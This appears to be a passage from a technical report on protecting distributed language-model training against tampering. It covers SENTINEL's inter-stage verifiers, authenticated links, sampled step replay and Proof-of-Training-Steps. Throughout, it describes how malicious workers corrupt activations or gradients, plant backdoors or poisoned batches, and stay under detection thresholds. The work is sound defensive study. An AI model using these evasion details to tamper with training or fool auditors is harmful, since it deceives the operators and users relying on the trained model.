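Comparisons between sites depend on an honest majority, and a narrow majority gives much weaker protection than a large one. For M sites of which b are bad, Ruan and colleagues cite a proof that no aggregation rule can achieve a κ smaller than

b / (M − 2b)

With one bad site among ten, the limit is 1/8. With one among five it is 1/3, and with one among three it is 1. A limit of 1 is a weak guarantee. For example, if two honest sites send the values 0 and 1, the correct average is 0.5. If the third site sends a large negative number, the median is 0, which is as far from the correct average as either honest value.

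With two sites, one of them bad, the denominator is zero, so there is no finite guarantee. If one site sends 0 and the other sends 1, either could be the honest one, and the median equals the average. After 10,000 steps the operator may be certain that the sites differ persistently but still can't tell which is bad, because the evidence would look the same if their roles were reversed.

Majority comparisons between sites depend on independent control, not on the number of machines. Five sites that use the same administrator accounts or install the same altered software can all be compromised together, and their agreement would make the one honest site look like the one that was tampered with. An operator who relies on these comparisons should therefore know which sites share owners, staff, software suppliers and cloud accounts.

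When there are only two owners and their sites disagree, something outside both sites has to determine which is right. This can be a third site, if it is independent of the other two, or a machine that both owners trust. The machine doesn't have to train the whole model, because recomputing a few of the disputed steps can show which site was wrong.

Another option is to judge updates against trusted data. *Bant* (2025) assigns workers trust scores based on a trial function and extends the method to training with several local steps between exchanges. Ruan and colleagues point out that such methods usually need clean data on the server, which many operators lack. An organisation that selects its own training text is more likely to have clean data. But if the trusted data never contains a backdoor's trigger, an update that plants the backdoor can still get a good score.

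## Checking signals between pipeline stages

Robust aggregation and running totals compare workers that all estimate the same gradient. In a pipeline, neighbouring stages also exchange activations and activation gradients, and *The Life of a Token* (2026) notes that no step synchronises these values across all the workers. An operator who protects only the averaging of parameter gradients therefore leaves much of the traffic unchecked. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls decentralised pipeline training well established.

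### Why averaging defences don't transfer

A server can discard an outlying gradient because the remaining ones still estimate the same quantity. A pipeline stage can't repair a suspicious activation by using values from other workers, because those workers may be processing different text. For example, if eight workers hold copies of layer 5, one might send activations for a recipe and another for a court ruling. The next stage needs the recipe's activations to predict the recipe's next word, and the average of all eight would represent neither text.

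*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives several more reasons why signals between stages are hard to check. Many operators run only one pipeline, so a stage has no values from other pipelines to compare with its own. Each stage depends entirely on the one before it, so an honest worker that receives false values can only process them and pass them on. Activations also vary more with the training text than gradients do. Finally, every boundary between stages needs its own check.

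Their remedy is redundant computation: a second worker repeats the calculation and the software compares the results. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that full duplication gives perfect detection but calculate that it halves training speed. They built SENTINEL to avoid that slowdown.

### How an early error spreads

The stage that raises an alarm is not necessarily the one at fault, because later stages can enlarge an earlier error. Suppose a worker's output is slightly wrong and each later stage enlarges the error by 20%. After ten of these stages, the error is 6.2 times its original size. An alarm set at three times the original error would first go off at the seventh, even though the worker there is honest. Real stages don't all enlarge errors by the same factor, and some may shrink them.

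A wrong activation affects more of the model than a wrong activation gradient. It changes the input to every later stage and therefore the loss, whose gradients then flow back through all the stages. A wrong activation gradient reaches only the earlier stages.

Errors also build up without tampering. *Subspace Networks* (2025) explains that compression in a pipeline adds a separate error at each layer and that these errors accumulate, whereas data parallelism can compress the whole gradient in one operation. Operators should therefore measure normal variation separately for each stage, with compression switched on.

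### How SENTINEL checks a signal

SENTINEL sends every signal between stages through a verifier, a computer that the operator trusts. The verifier checks whether the signal resembles recent ones from the same stage, rather than repeating the worker's calculation, and needs no GPU to do so. At the cloud prices Dolatabadi and colleagues quote for a 4-billion-parameter model, a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour and a worker about $1.21. Pluralis-8B relayed activations through a coordinating computer, and a computer in that position could also check them.

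Each verifier keeps a moving average m of its stage's activations. If d workers share the stage and worker r sends h_{t,r} at step t, the update is

m_t = β m_{t−1} + (1 − β)(h_{t,1} + … + h_{t,d})/d

A second moving average covers the activation gradients. In the main test, β was 0.9 for activations, which averages over roughly the last ten steps, and 0.8 for gradients, which averages over roughly the last five. The verifier compares each new signal with the average from the previous step and leaves flagged signals out of the update.

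The average describes what is typical for the stage across many texts. It doesn't predict what a worker should send for one particular text, so honest signals differ from it as well. SENTINEL measures the difference in four ways:

- The mean absolute difference is the average gap between the signal and the moving average, entry by entry, ignoring signs.
- The normalised Euclidean distance rescales both vectors to mean zero and standard deviation one, then averages the squared gaps. If each vector is rescaled by its own mean and spread, the result is 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between them, so it responds to the pattern of the values and not to their overall size.
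- The sign flip ratio is the share of entries whose sign differs from the sign in the moving average.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both vectors onto random directions and measures how far one set of values would have to shift to match the other.

A worker is flagged if it exceeds the limit on any one of the four measures. When Dolatabadi and colleagues used each measure alone against a mixture of corruptions, the final validation loss ranged from 3.88 to 10.27, compared with 3.83 when they used all four together.

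The limits come from a warm-up period in which every worker is honest. The verifier records the distances of ordinary signals and finds their quartiles q₁, q₂ and q₃, which divide the sorted distances into four equal groups. It then flags a distance Γ when

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁)

The conventional value of k is 1.5, which would flag about 4.3% of honest signals if the distances followed a Gaussian. That is far too many, so the software adjusts k until the share of recent accepted distances outside the limits is near a target. It also recalculates the quartiles over the last 100 steps so that the limits adjust as training changes the distances.

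The target false-alarm rate has to be very low because each worker is checked eight times per step, four times for activations and four for gradients. If each check had an independent 1% false-alarm rate, an honest worker would trigger a flag about every 13 steps. The main test used targets of 0.01% for activations and 0.1% for gradients. But 100 steps from eight workers give at most 800 distances per measure, too few to estimate a rate of 0.01%. With such a target, the limits end up near the most extreme recent values, so a long run will produce some false alarms.

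SENTINEL allows for this by counting violations. Five mild violations lead to a permanent ban, but 100 clean steps in a row reduce the count by one. A deviation about 100 times beyond the limit leads to an immediate ban.

### Keeping the blame on the right worker

When a verifier flags a worker's activations, it signals to the verifiers at later stages that the batch is tainted. They still pass the batch along, but they leave it out of their statistics and don't count its anomalies against the workers that process it. During the backward pass, the verifiers send their stored average gradient in place of the gradient computed from the tainted batch. The average doesn't match the text in the batch, so the step loses some information, but Dolatabadi and colleagues saw no effect on the loss curves.

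The warning helps only if the verifier nearest the source notices the error. If that verifier misses it and a later one catches it, the violation counts against an honest worker. In SWARM, a training framework that sends each batch to whichever worker is available, one undetected malicious worker can contaminate the moving averages of every verifier, and they may then start flagging all the honest workers at a stage. The damage is more contained in a fixed layout, where at worst the verifiers falsely accuse every worker in one chain.

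If a SENTINEL verifier flags more than half of a stage's workers at once, it treats the change as natural, doesn't mark the batches as tainted, and lets its averages adapt. A new mixture of training data could cause this, but so could altered software on most of the machines. An operator should log every such event and look for a planned change that explains it. If there is none, recomputing one of the affected batches on a trusted machine would show whether the workers' outputs were correct.

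### What the tests found

The main test trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on web text for 5,000 steps, with 128 workers arranged in 16 stages of eight. A quarter of the workers were malicious at every stage except the first and the last two, where Dolatabadi and colleagues assume all workers are honest. Only a quarter of the malicious workers were active at a time, which made the test easier. Checking began after 1,000 attack-free steps. Without an attack, the final validation loss was 3.82.

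| Corrupted signal | Share of malicious workers caught | Variants tested | Final loss without checks | Final loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 92% to 100% | 12 | 3.89 to 11.76 | 3.81 to 3.84 |
| Activation gradients | 100% | 5 | 3.94 to 10.81 | 3.82 to 3.83 |
| Activation gradients | 75% to 79% | 3 | 4.17 to 4.22 | 3.94 to 3.97 |
| Activation gradients | None | 4 | 3.89 to 3.99 | 3.89 to 3.99 |

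SENTINEL did very well on activations. In nine of the twelve variants, the average ban came within seven steps, close to the minimum of five for mild violations. Its results for gradients were mixed, and it caught no attackers in a third of the variants.

The largest model had 4 billion parameters and was trained across 176 workers. SENTINEL caught 69% of the malicious workers, and 95% of the workers it flagged were malicious. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 in a clean run. These results are encouraging for larger models, but the malicious workers corrupted only activations, which SENTINEL handles best. The run also covered only about 490 million tokens (5,000 steps of 96 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long), which is very early in training for a model of that size.

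Detection was less reliable in some other settings. In a test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL missed two of eight kinds of corruption entirely, and for another kind, more than 60% of the workers it flagged were honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues had tuned it little for this model. They also trained two smaller models for 30,000 steps. The 0.6-billion-parameter model finished within about 0.01 of the clean loss on all three datasets, but the model with about 0.28 billion parameters finished 0.10 above the clean loss on one dataset.

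A trial on 128 separate cloud machines used SWARM with 32 verifiers, each keeping its own averages. SENTINEL caught 75% of malicious workers when they corrupted only gradients and 67% when they corrupted both kinds of signal. It flagged no honest workers, and training did not diverge. The trial lasted only 2,500 steps, so it mainly shows that the method can run on an ordinary network with machines that have no direct connection to each other.

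To measure the moving average's contribution, Dolatabadi and colleagues removed it and compared each signal only with the current step's average. This version still caught every malicious worker, but 77% of the workers it flagged were honest, and the final loss rose from 3.83 to 6.25. Comparing signals with earlier steps therefore matters in pipelines as well as in gradient averaging. The experiment covered only one kind of activation corruption, and it doesn't separate the harm done by wrongful bans from that done by false values that got through before a ban.

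SENTINEL's memory is short compared with the thousands of steps needed to detect a small constant bias. Its verifiers already calculate each worker's distance from the moving average at every step, so an operator could run a cumulative-sum test on those distances for each worker. The test would need a separate baseline, because the moving average adapts to gradual changes.

In another test, the adversary knew how the verifier calculates its reference and used this knowledge to try to look normal. SENTINEL caught every malicious worker, and the final loss was 3.82 to 3.84, compared with 7.78 without checks. Dolatabadi and colleagues explain that the adversary sees only part of what enters the verifier's average, and that the honest majority supplies the rest. Because this attack severely damaged the model without checks, the result provides little evidence about an informed adversary who wants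 a smaller or more specific change. In a separate test where most of the malicious workers acted together, false alarms rose significantly.

### Whether missed corruption is harmless

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks SENTINEL misses have little effect on training. Their results partly support this, since the corruption that destroyed an unprotected model was almost always easy to detect. But in the main test, some undetected gradient corruption left the loss at 3.99 instead of 3.82, which raises perplexity from about 46 to 54. That 0.17 gap is more than 20 times the standard deviation in final loss (0.004 to 0.008) when they repeated two other attack tests with five random seeds.

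The gap is obvious in the experiment because the experiment includes a clean run for comparison. Operators of a large run rarely have one, so they might see a loss that falls steadily to 3.99 and conclude that the data was a little harder than expected or the learning rate slightly wrong.

The claim of little harm also rests on a theorem, whose proof has three steps. Let γ be the share of malicious workers at a stage, τ the detection threshold and L_Ω the most that a distance measure can change per unit of change in its inputs. The proof begins by limiting the size ε of an undetected change:

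ε ≤ τ / (L_Ω(1 + γ))

Next, it calculates how far such a change can move the stage's averaged parameter gradient. The answer is at most ζ = γGε, where G depends on how much the stage and all the later ones can enlarge an error. Finally, it bounds the average squared gradient of the loss over T steps by

(L₀ − L*)/(αT) + (Cζ² + Dσ²)/α

L₀ is the starting loss, L* is a lower limit on the loss, σ² is the variance of the batch noise, and α, C and D depend on the optimizer's settings and the smoothness of the loss. The first part shrinks to zero as the run continues, but the second remains. The term due to tampering grows with the square of the threshold τ, so halving τ cuts the term to a quarter but causes more false alarms.

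The proof doesn't establish the limit on ε. It shows that changes below this limit stay under the threshold, then assumes the reverse, that all changes under the threshold are below the limit. A distance measure reduces a long vector to a single number, so two very different vectors can be equally far from the average, just as two different gradients can have the same norm. The theorem therefore limits the harm from small changes, but it doesn't show that all undetected changes are small.

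Even for small changes, the bound is hard to use in practice. It assumes a fixed threshold and the momentum SGD optimizer, but the experiments used adaptive thresholds and AdamW. The factor G multiplies the effects of all the later stages, so it can be very large for an early stage, and nobody knows its value for a real language model. A small average gradient means only that training is near a point where the loss stops changing. Many different models meet that condition, some with a higher loss than others.

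The theorem also does not cover backdoors, because it concerns only the average loss on the training text. Ersoy and colleagues planted a backdoor during fine-tuning while controlling only one intermediate stage, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that SENTINEL does not address. Most of the attacks that SENTINEL misses have little effect on the average loss, but such attacks could still plant a backdoor.

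*ZORRO* (2025) does target backdoors, but in split learning, where different parties hold different layers, as in pipeline training. Participants check each other's model updates for unusual frequency patterns and use zero-knowledge proofs to show they ran the check correctly without revealing their parameters. The method makes no assumption about the share of malicious participants. However, its participants train the input and output layers, while the malicious workers in SENTINEL's tests were in the middle of a large language model. An operator would have to test the method in a pipeline before relying on it there.

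### What an operator has to supply

SENTINEL needs a period of honest training to set its first limits. When checking started too early in the tests, it flagged many honest workers, and these false alarms subsided only after about 1,000 steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest starting with machines the operator owns and admitting outsiders later. In their example of a 40-layer model, the operator runs one complete pipeline of 40 workers and then adds 280 outside workers. Keeping the original pipeline throughout the run ensures that every stage has at least one trusted worker.

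The verifiers must also be trustworthy. Each one can read and replace the signals that pass through it and can ban the workers that sent them, so an intruder who controls a verifier has more power than one who controls a worker. The first and last stages also need honest workers, because SENTINEL can't detect corrupted input text or corrupted labels used to compute the loss.

An honest majority at each stage is harder to secure than an honest majority overall. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that if the operator assigns workers at random to p stages of d workers each, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that the total number of malicious workers is no more than

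dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

Here ε is the accepted risk of failure. For the main test's layout of 16 stages with eight workers each, and a 5% risk, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee. With 100 workers per stage, it allows 528 malicious workers out of 1,600, or about a third.

A cautious formula accounts for only part of the problem with small stages. If each worker independently has a one-in-four chance of being malicious, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of the 16 stages has four or more malicious workers out of eight. The main test avoided this by fixing the number of malicious workers at two per stage. An operator with few workers per stage can't rely on random assignment and has to decide which workers hold which layers.

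Averaging parameter gradients among workers at the same stage needs its own protection, because SENTINEL doesn't check those gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined SENTINEL with Krum and Bulyan, two established rules for robust aggregation. The final losses were 3.87 and 3.88, against 3.83 with ordinary averaging under similar conditions, so the two kinds of defence can run together with only a slightly higher loss. The malicious workers corrupted only the signals between stages, so the experiment doesn't show how well the combination protects the averaging.

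These requirements affect how organisations should divide a model between sites. If one organisation runs every copy of the first 20 layers and another runs every copy of the last 20, an intruder who controls either organisation's systems could alter all the workers at that stage together, and SENTINEL would treat the result as a natural shift. Spreading the copies of each stage across several owners makes it possible to compare one owner's workers with another's, but the sites then have to average parameters or gradients over their slow links. If the links can't carry that traffic, the organisations need to recompute some of the batches on machines that no single owner controls.

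## Authenticating updates and recomputing sampled steps

Robust aggregation, running totals and SENTINEL all measure how closely an update resembles other updates, so they need an honest baseline and can miss a change that stays close to it. Operators can avoid both problems by comparing a value with the exact value it should have. The receiver can use message authentication to check whether an update changed in transit, and an auditor can recompute the update to check whether the sender calculated it correctly. Both checks work even if the change has no effect on the loss.

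### How a receiver recognises an altered message

The two machines first agree on a secret key. For each message, the sender combines the key, the message and a number it will never use again into a short authentication tag, often 128 bits long, and sends the tag with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation on the message it received. If the message changed on the way, the tags almost certainly differ, and the receiver discards the message. Someone without the key can't calculate the right tag for an altered message, and a random guess at a 128-bit tag has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right.

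One gradient of Pluralis-8B has about 138 billion bits. Flipping even one makes the check fail as surely as replacing them all, whether or not the change affects the gradient norm or lies in a flat direction. The operator doesn't need a period of honest training to calibrate the check.

Ordinary error-detecting codes don't give this protection. Ma and colleagues assumed that values travelled intact between their machines because the network used parity checks or error-correcting codes, which catch accidental errors. But these codes involve no secret, so someone who alters a message can also calculate a matching code. Encryption without authentication isn't enough either, because with some ciphers a person who can't read a message can still change bits in it, and the receiver will decrypt the result without noticing.

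The usual solution is Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which both encrypts and authenticates data. Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* specifies GCM and a variant, GMAC, that authenticates data without encrypting it. GMAC could suit a run whose updates are public.

According to NIST, the US standards institute, the security of GCM depends strongly on the length of the tag and on never using the same one-time number for two messages. In its decision to revise the GCM standard, NIST (2024) said it would drop support for tags shorter than 96 bits. Large training runs restart often, and a machine that restarts with its old key and resets its message counter to zero will repeat one-time numbers, so the software should agree on a new key after every restart.

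The tag should also cover the run name, the step number and the sending site. Otherwise someone could record a genuine update and resend it at a later step, and its tag might still be valid.

When many sites receive the same update, a digital signature works better than a shared key. Anyone who holds a shared key can produce a valid tag, so the tag doesn't prove which of them sent the message. With a signature, only the sender holds the private key, and everyone else can verify the signature with the public key. Signatures also help in runs like Covenant-72B, where participants exchange updates through cloud storage. An encrypted connection protects an upload only until it reaches the storage service, but a signature on the file lets the final recipient detect a change made there.

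### Encryption on the links between sites

IEEE's *802.1AE* standard, first published in 2006 and better known as MACsec, protects each frame (a packet on an Ethernet link). The devices on the link confirm each other's identity and elect one as the key server, which distributes the keys for the traffic. Extreme Networks' *MACsec Operation* describes how the receiving switch recalculates each frame's authentication tag and discards the frame if the tag doesn't match.

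This adds little overhead at training bandwidths. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of Ethernet To 800G And MACsec Encryption* explains that MACsec can run at full speed on links of 10 to 800 gigabits per second if hardware does all the processing. Google's four-region run used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *MACsec*, a page by the network software vendor IP Infusion, puts the overhead at about 32 bytes per frame. That is about 2% of a 1,500-byte frame and would add roughly 0.37 gigabytes to a 17-gigabyte gradient.

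MACsec numbers its frames, and the original version allowed about 4.3 billion (2³²) per key, so fast links use up keys quickly. An 800-gigabit link can carry up to 1.19 billion small packets per second, which would use up a key in 3.6 seconds. At 5 gigabits per second with 1,500-byte frames, a key would last just under three hours. A 2013 amendment raised the limit, and IP Infusion's software can change keys on a schedule without losing packets.

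MACsec's main weakness is that it protects traffic only between neighbouring devices. An answer in the AWS forum thread *transit gateway to aws instance encryption* points out that the switches and routers along the path still have access to the unencrypted packets. Someone who controls one of them could alter an update before it is encrypted again, and the altered version would carry a valid tag on the next link. Operators can close this gap with IPsec or TLS, which can protect traffic end to end between the training machines. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that MACsec, IPsec and a newer protocol for AI networks have complementary roles and that none is sufficient on its own.

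Cloud providers already authenticate much of this traffic, but the exceptions matter for multi-site training. Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit* (2025) describes session keys that are specific to each pair of communicating hosts and change periodically. Where possible, network cards handle the encryption, both within and between data centres. Virtual machines get this protection automatically when they communicate over internal addresses, but customers have to set up their own encryption for external addresses. The document also excludes the high-speed connections between chips inside Google's AI supercomputers and the links between customers' own data centres and Google's.

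AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists many machine types, including those with recent AI chips, whose hardware automatically encrypts and authenticates traffic between them. AWS says this doesn't affect network performance. It works only if both machines are in the same region and the traffic doesn't pass through a load balancer or similar device. AWS also encrypts traffic between regions, but the document specifies authenticated encryption only for traffic between machines. An operator training across regions or across two providers should therefore add authentication in the training software.

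Defaults can also change when engineers reroute traffic. AWS offers an enforcement mode and a monitoring mode, which records in the network logs whether each flow was encrypted. An auditor can use these logs to check that protection stayed on for the whole run. Logging every failed tag by link and step also makes sense. A few failures may come from faulty equipment, but repeated failures on one link need an explanation even if the receiver discarded every altered message.

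### A valid tag on a false update

Authentication can't expose a compromised machine. If an intruder or altered software changes the gradient in the machine's memory before the machine creates the tag, every receiver will accept the false version.

The security company Eclypsium demonstrated a related attack in 2026. Its researchers remotely altered a model's weights in a server's memory and changed the model's answers, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. They needed access to one of the small auxiliary computers that help run the server, and certain security settings had to be off. Nvidia, whose platform they used, replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection can block them. Two outside experts found the work credible.

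The demonstration involved a model answering questions, not one in training, and it doesn't show how often such attacks happen. But a training server also holds its gradients in memory before it sends them. The device that encrypts the traffic can be a weak point too. Lyakhov's *bootkit in front of a bootkit* showed this for a processor that handles networking and encryption for the host. Operators therefore need to check the calculation itself.

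### Replaying a step

To replay a site's gradient, an auditor needs the parameters at the start of the step, the batch of text, the random seeds and the exact software version. To check the resulting parameter change, the auditor also needs the optimizer's running averages. For a model the size of Pluralis-8B, the parameters and both of AdamW's averages take about 103 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Saving them at each of 100,000 steps would take about 10 petabytes.

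Most runs save checkpoints much less often. With one checkpoint every 100 steps, an auditor who picks a step at random has to replay about 50 steps on average to check it. Auditing a random 1% of the steps would repeat more than a third of the run, even if the auditor never replays the same step twice.

A short buffer greatly reduces the storage needed. The operator keeps the starting states of the last ten steps, which take up about a terabyte, and decides at random after each step whether to save its starting state for an audit. The auditor replays only the selected steps and can delete each state afterwards.

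The draw of steps to recompute has to come after the site has committed to its results, because otherwise a dishonest site could compute the selected steps correctly and alter the others. To commit, the site publishes a cryptographic hash of its update and of the data and parameters it used. A hash is a short string of bits calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. If a step is selected, the site hands over the files, and the auditor checks them against the hashes before recomputing anything. A site that can't produce the files fails the audit, because it may be withholding them to hide tampering.

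When two organisations share a run, neither should choose alone which steps to recompute. Each can publish the hash of a secret random number before the sites commit to a step. After the sites have committed, both organisations reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one organisation chose its number at random and kept it secret. If either refuses to reveal its number, the step should count as selected.

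In a pipeline, an auditor can replay a single stage by doing only that stage's share of the computation. This requires the stage's parameters, the activations it received and the activation gradients that came back. The auditor should compare the activations and gradients with the neighbouring stages' signed records, because even a correct calculation gives a wrong output if its inputs were altered.

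Averaging needs a separate check, since a false average reaches every site. With ten sites and 8.6 billion parameters, recomputing the average takes about 86 billion additions, less than a millionth of the arithmetic in a training step with 8.4 million tokens. The main burden is sending an auditor ten gradients of 17 gigabytes each, which random sketches avoid. After all the values are final, the operator draws a random projection. Each site uses it to sketch its own gradient, and an honest recipient sketches the average it received. The average of the sites' sketches should match the sketch of the average, apart from rounding. Sites can perform this check at every step, but it verifies only the averaging, not the individual gradients.

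### Why honest results can differ

Honest machines can calculate slightly different gradients from the same data if they add numbers in different orders, because they round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, the result rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

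Deterministic software fixes the order of operations, so matching machines give identical results. An auditor can compare hashes of these results, typically 32 bytes each, without transferring the gradients. A mismatch does not prove tampering, since it may come from a hardware fault or a difference in software versions, but the auditor no longer has to decide whether it is large enough to matter.

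Sites with different chips need a tolerance instead. Suppose honest recomputations typically differ from the original by 0.1% of the gradient's length, and the auditor accepts differences up to 0.2%. If rounding errors and tampering point in unrelated directions, a deliberate change of about 0.17% or more would exceed the tolerance. A 0.17% change at right angles to the gradient would raise its norm by only about 0.00015%.

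Changes smaller than the tolerance pass any one audit, but the auditor can add up the differences from many audits. Suppose a site's gradients are all about the same length and carry a constant error of 0.02%. Over 1,000 audited steps, the error adds up to 20% of a gradient's length, while rounding differences of 0.1% in unrelated directions add up to only about 3.2%. But two types of chip may round in consistently different ways, so the auditor should first measure how the total grows between two machines known to be free of tampering.

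### Duplicating work during the run

A shadow replica is a second machine that does the same work as the first while training continues. Ma and colleagues used a version of this setup to study faulty hardware, and always compared the two machines' results on the healthy machine so that a fault couldn't corrupt the comparison. Operators need the same precaution against an intruder, who could also corrupt the comparison.

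Shadowing every site doubles the computation. When sites exchange gradients at every step, one shadow can cover several sites in turn, because they all start the step with identical parameters and the shadow only needs the chosen site's batch. With ten equal sites, one extra site adds 10% to the computation and can check each of the others at about 10% of the steps. The operator should choose the site at random after all ten have committed to their gradients. With DiLoCo-style training, the shadow has to follow one site through a whole round of local steps. Like the sites in a majority comparison, the shadow must be under independent control.

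A simpler test is to run a standard job on each machine and compare the output with known correct values. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study did this with a small language-model training run before putting machines into service. This helps find failing chips, but altered software could detect the test and behave normally while it runs. It can't do this when the audit uses real training steps selected after they have run.

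Operators can also give the same piece of work to several ordinary workers. If at most q workers are bad, q + 1 copies guarantee at least one honest result, so any false result causes a disagreement. Settling the disagreement by majority vote takes 2q + 1 copies. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, note that DRACO, an earlier method, needs this many copies to recover the exact gradient, and that no method can do it with fewer. Protecting against two bad workers this way therefore means doing all the work five times. Using a trusted machine to settle disagreements takes less computation, because it recomputes only the pieces on which two copies disagree.

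Their own method, Aspis, spreads the copies so that every pair of workers shares some work. With seven workers and three copies of each piece, it divides the batch into 35 pieces, one for each possible group of three workers. Each worker processes 15 pieces and shares five of them with each other worker. If at most two workers are bad, an honest worker can disagree only with those two, so the server flags anyone who disagrees with three or more. This rule never flags an honest worker if honest results match exactly. It doesn't catch every bad worker, and two bad workers can outvote an honest one on a piece that all three share.

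The number of pieces grows quickly. With 50 workers and three copies, Aspis needs 19,600 pieces, almost ten times the number of sequences in one of Pluralis-8B's batches. Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore developed a second version, Aspis+, that works with much smaller batches and reshuffles the assignments at every step. In their experiments, it found all the bad workers within about five steps. However, it assumes weaker adversaries who are randomly placed and can do little to collude.

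Language models also make the amount of data sent a problem, because each worker returns a separate gradient for every piece. For a model the size of Pluralis-8B, each worker would have to send about 258 gigabytes per step for 15 gradients. If the software is deterministic, workers could instead send the total gradient and one hash per piece, but the operator would still have to check some totals against the pieces. Both versions also rely on a trusted server that holds the data and assigns the work, so they suit one organisation's sites better than partners who keep their data private.

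### Proof-of-learning and small weight changes

Proof-of-training protocols use recomputation to check a trainer the auditor doesn't trust. In proof-of-learning, an early approach, the trainer records the data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints. The auditor retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next and checks whether the result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint.

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach takes a lot of computation for language models and is ineffective against small changes to the weights, which are enough to plant a backdoor. The way rounding differences grow during training helps explain why small changes are hard to detect. If training amplifies the distance between two copies by 2% per step, an initial rounding difference grows about sevenfold over 100 steps and about 20,000-fold over 500. The auditor's tolerance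 must allow for this growth so that an honest trainer's result is accepted. A small deliberate change, especially one near the end of the interval, can then fall within the tolerance.

Shorter intervals reduce the problem but require more checkpoints. With deterministic software on matching hardware, the tolerance can be zero for an interval of any length.

### How Proof-of-Training-Steps works

Seddik and colleagues shorten the interval to a single step. Their protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, is designed to expose a trainer who uses poisoned data but reports a clean batch. It works as follows:

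1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same parameters W_t.
2. The trainer performs one step and reports the new parameters, along with the batch, the optimizer, the random seeds and other details needed to repeat it.
3. The auditor runs the reported batch through the whole model but recalculates the update only for the last layers, starting with the output layer, which turns the model's internal values into scores for each possible next token.
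4. The auditor measures the distance between the recalculated weights of those layers and the trainer's.
5. If the distance is below a threshold ε, the auditor accepts the step and training continues. Otherwise the auditor rejects it.

In symbols, with r marking the selected layers, the auditor accepts the step if

‖W_audit^(r) − W_trainer^(r)‖ < ε

The auditor repeats honest training runs under different random conditions, records how far the results differ, and sets the threshold ε at a quantile of those distances. A threshold at the 99th percentile would flag about 1% of honest steps, or about 50 in an audit of 5,000.

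Freezing the earlier layers doesn't affect the result for one step, because the gradient of the last layers depends on the parameters at the start of the step, which the trainer and auditor share. Over several steps, the trainer updates its earlier layers while the auditor's stay frozen, so even an honest trainer's results drift away from the auditor's. Seddik and colleagues found that detection worsened as they increased the interval from one step to four.

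Verification takes less compute than training because the auditor skips most of the backward pass. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so the auditor does about a third of the work. This agrees with the measured result that verification was up to three times faster than training. Checking every step would still add about a third to the run's compute, but checking a random 5% of the steps would add less than 2%.

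Seddik and colleagues tested the protocol on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using two kinds of backdoor. One made the model refuse legitimate requests and the other made it comply with harmful ones. They divided the auditor's distance from a dishonest trainer by its distance from an honest one, so a ratio near 1 would indicate nothing unusual. When a tenth of the examples in a batch were poisoned, checking only the output layer markedly raised the ratio for three of the four models but was much less sensitive for the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B. Checking a few more layers improved detection for that model as well. In Falcon3-1B, the extra layers held only 3.7% of the parameters.

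They also tested a trainer who reported one step but secretly performed up to three more. These cases were easier to detect. With three hidden steps, the distance was more than three times as large as for a single poisoned step.

The results are promising for audits of small fine-tuning jobs, but they don't carry over directly to multi-site pre-training. All the experiments used a single type of GPU, and the method assumes that trainer and auditor have identical hardware. The method is also poorly suited to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the output layer unchanged.

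Poisoned text changes the gradients throughout the model, including the last layers, but someone who alters an update directly might leave the last layers unchanged. The protocol recomputes only the last layers, so it would miss such a change. An auditor who is worried about altered updates should therefore recompute all the layers, even though this takes the full compute of the step. The auditor can then also calculate the norm of the whole gradient, which gradient clipping depends on, instead of taking it from the trainer's log.

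### How many steps to audit

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and someone altered m of them. The auditor selects each step independently with probability p, nobody can predict the selection, and the check always recognises an altered step. The audit misses an altered step with probability 1 − p, so it misses all of them with probability

(1 − p)^m

If 100 steps were altered, auditing 1% of the run misses all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Auditing 5% reduces this to about 0.6%. If only ten steps were altered, auditing 5% misses all of them about 60% of the time.

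| Altered steps | Chance of missing all, 1% audit | Chance of missing all, 5% audit | Chance of missing all, 20% audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | Less than 0.0001% | Less than 0.0001% |

The chance that a random audit finds an altered step depends on the number of altered steps and the share of steps audited, not on the length of the run. For a 99% chance of finding at least one, an auditor must check about 0.5% of the run if 1,000 steps were altered, 4.5% if 100 were, and 37% if ten were. Random audits therefore work well for finding sustained tampering but poorly for finding a few isolated changes. Authentication and the averaging check require so little computation that the operator can apply them at every step and reserve sampling for the sites' own calculations.

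If the auditor replays whole intervals between checkpoints, the chance of missing every altered step depends on how those steps are grouped. With 1,000 intervals of 100 steps each, a 1% audit covers ten intervals. If the 100 altered steps are spread over 100 different intervals, the chance of missing them all is about 37%. If they all fall in one interval, it is 99%. Auditing individual steps through a short buffer avoids this dependence.

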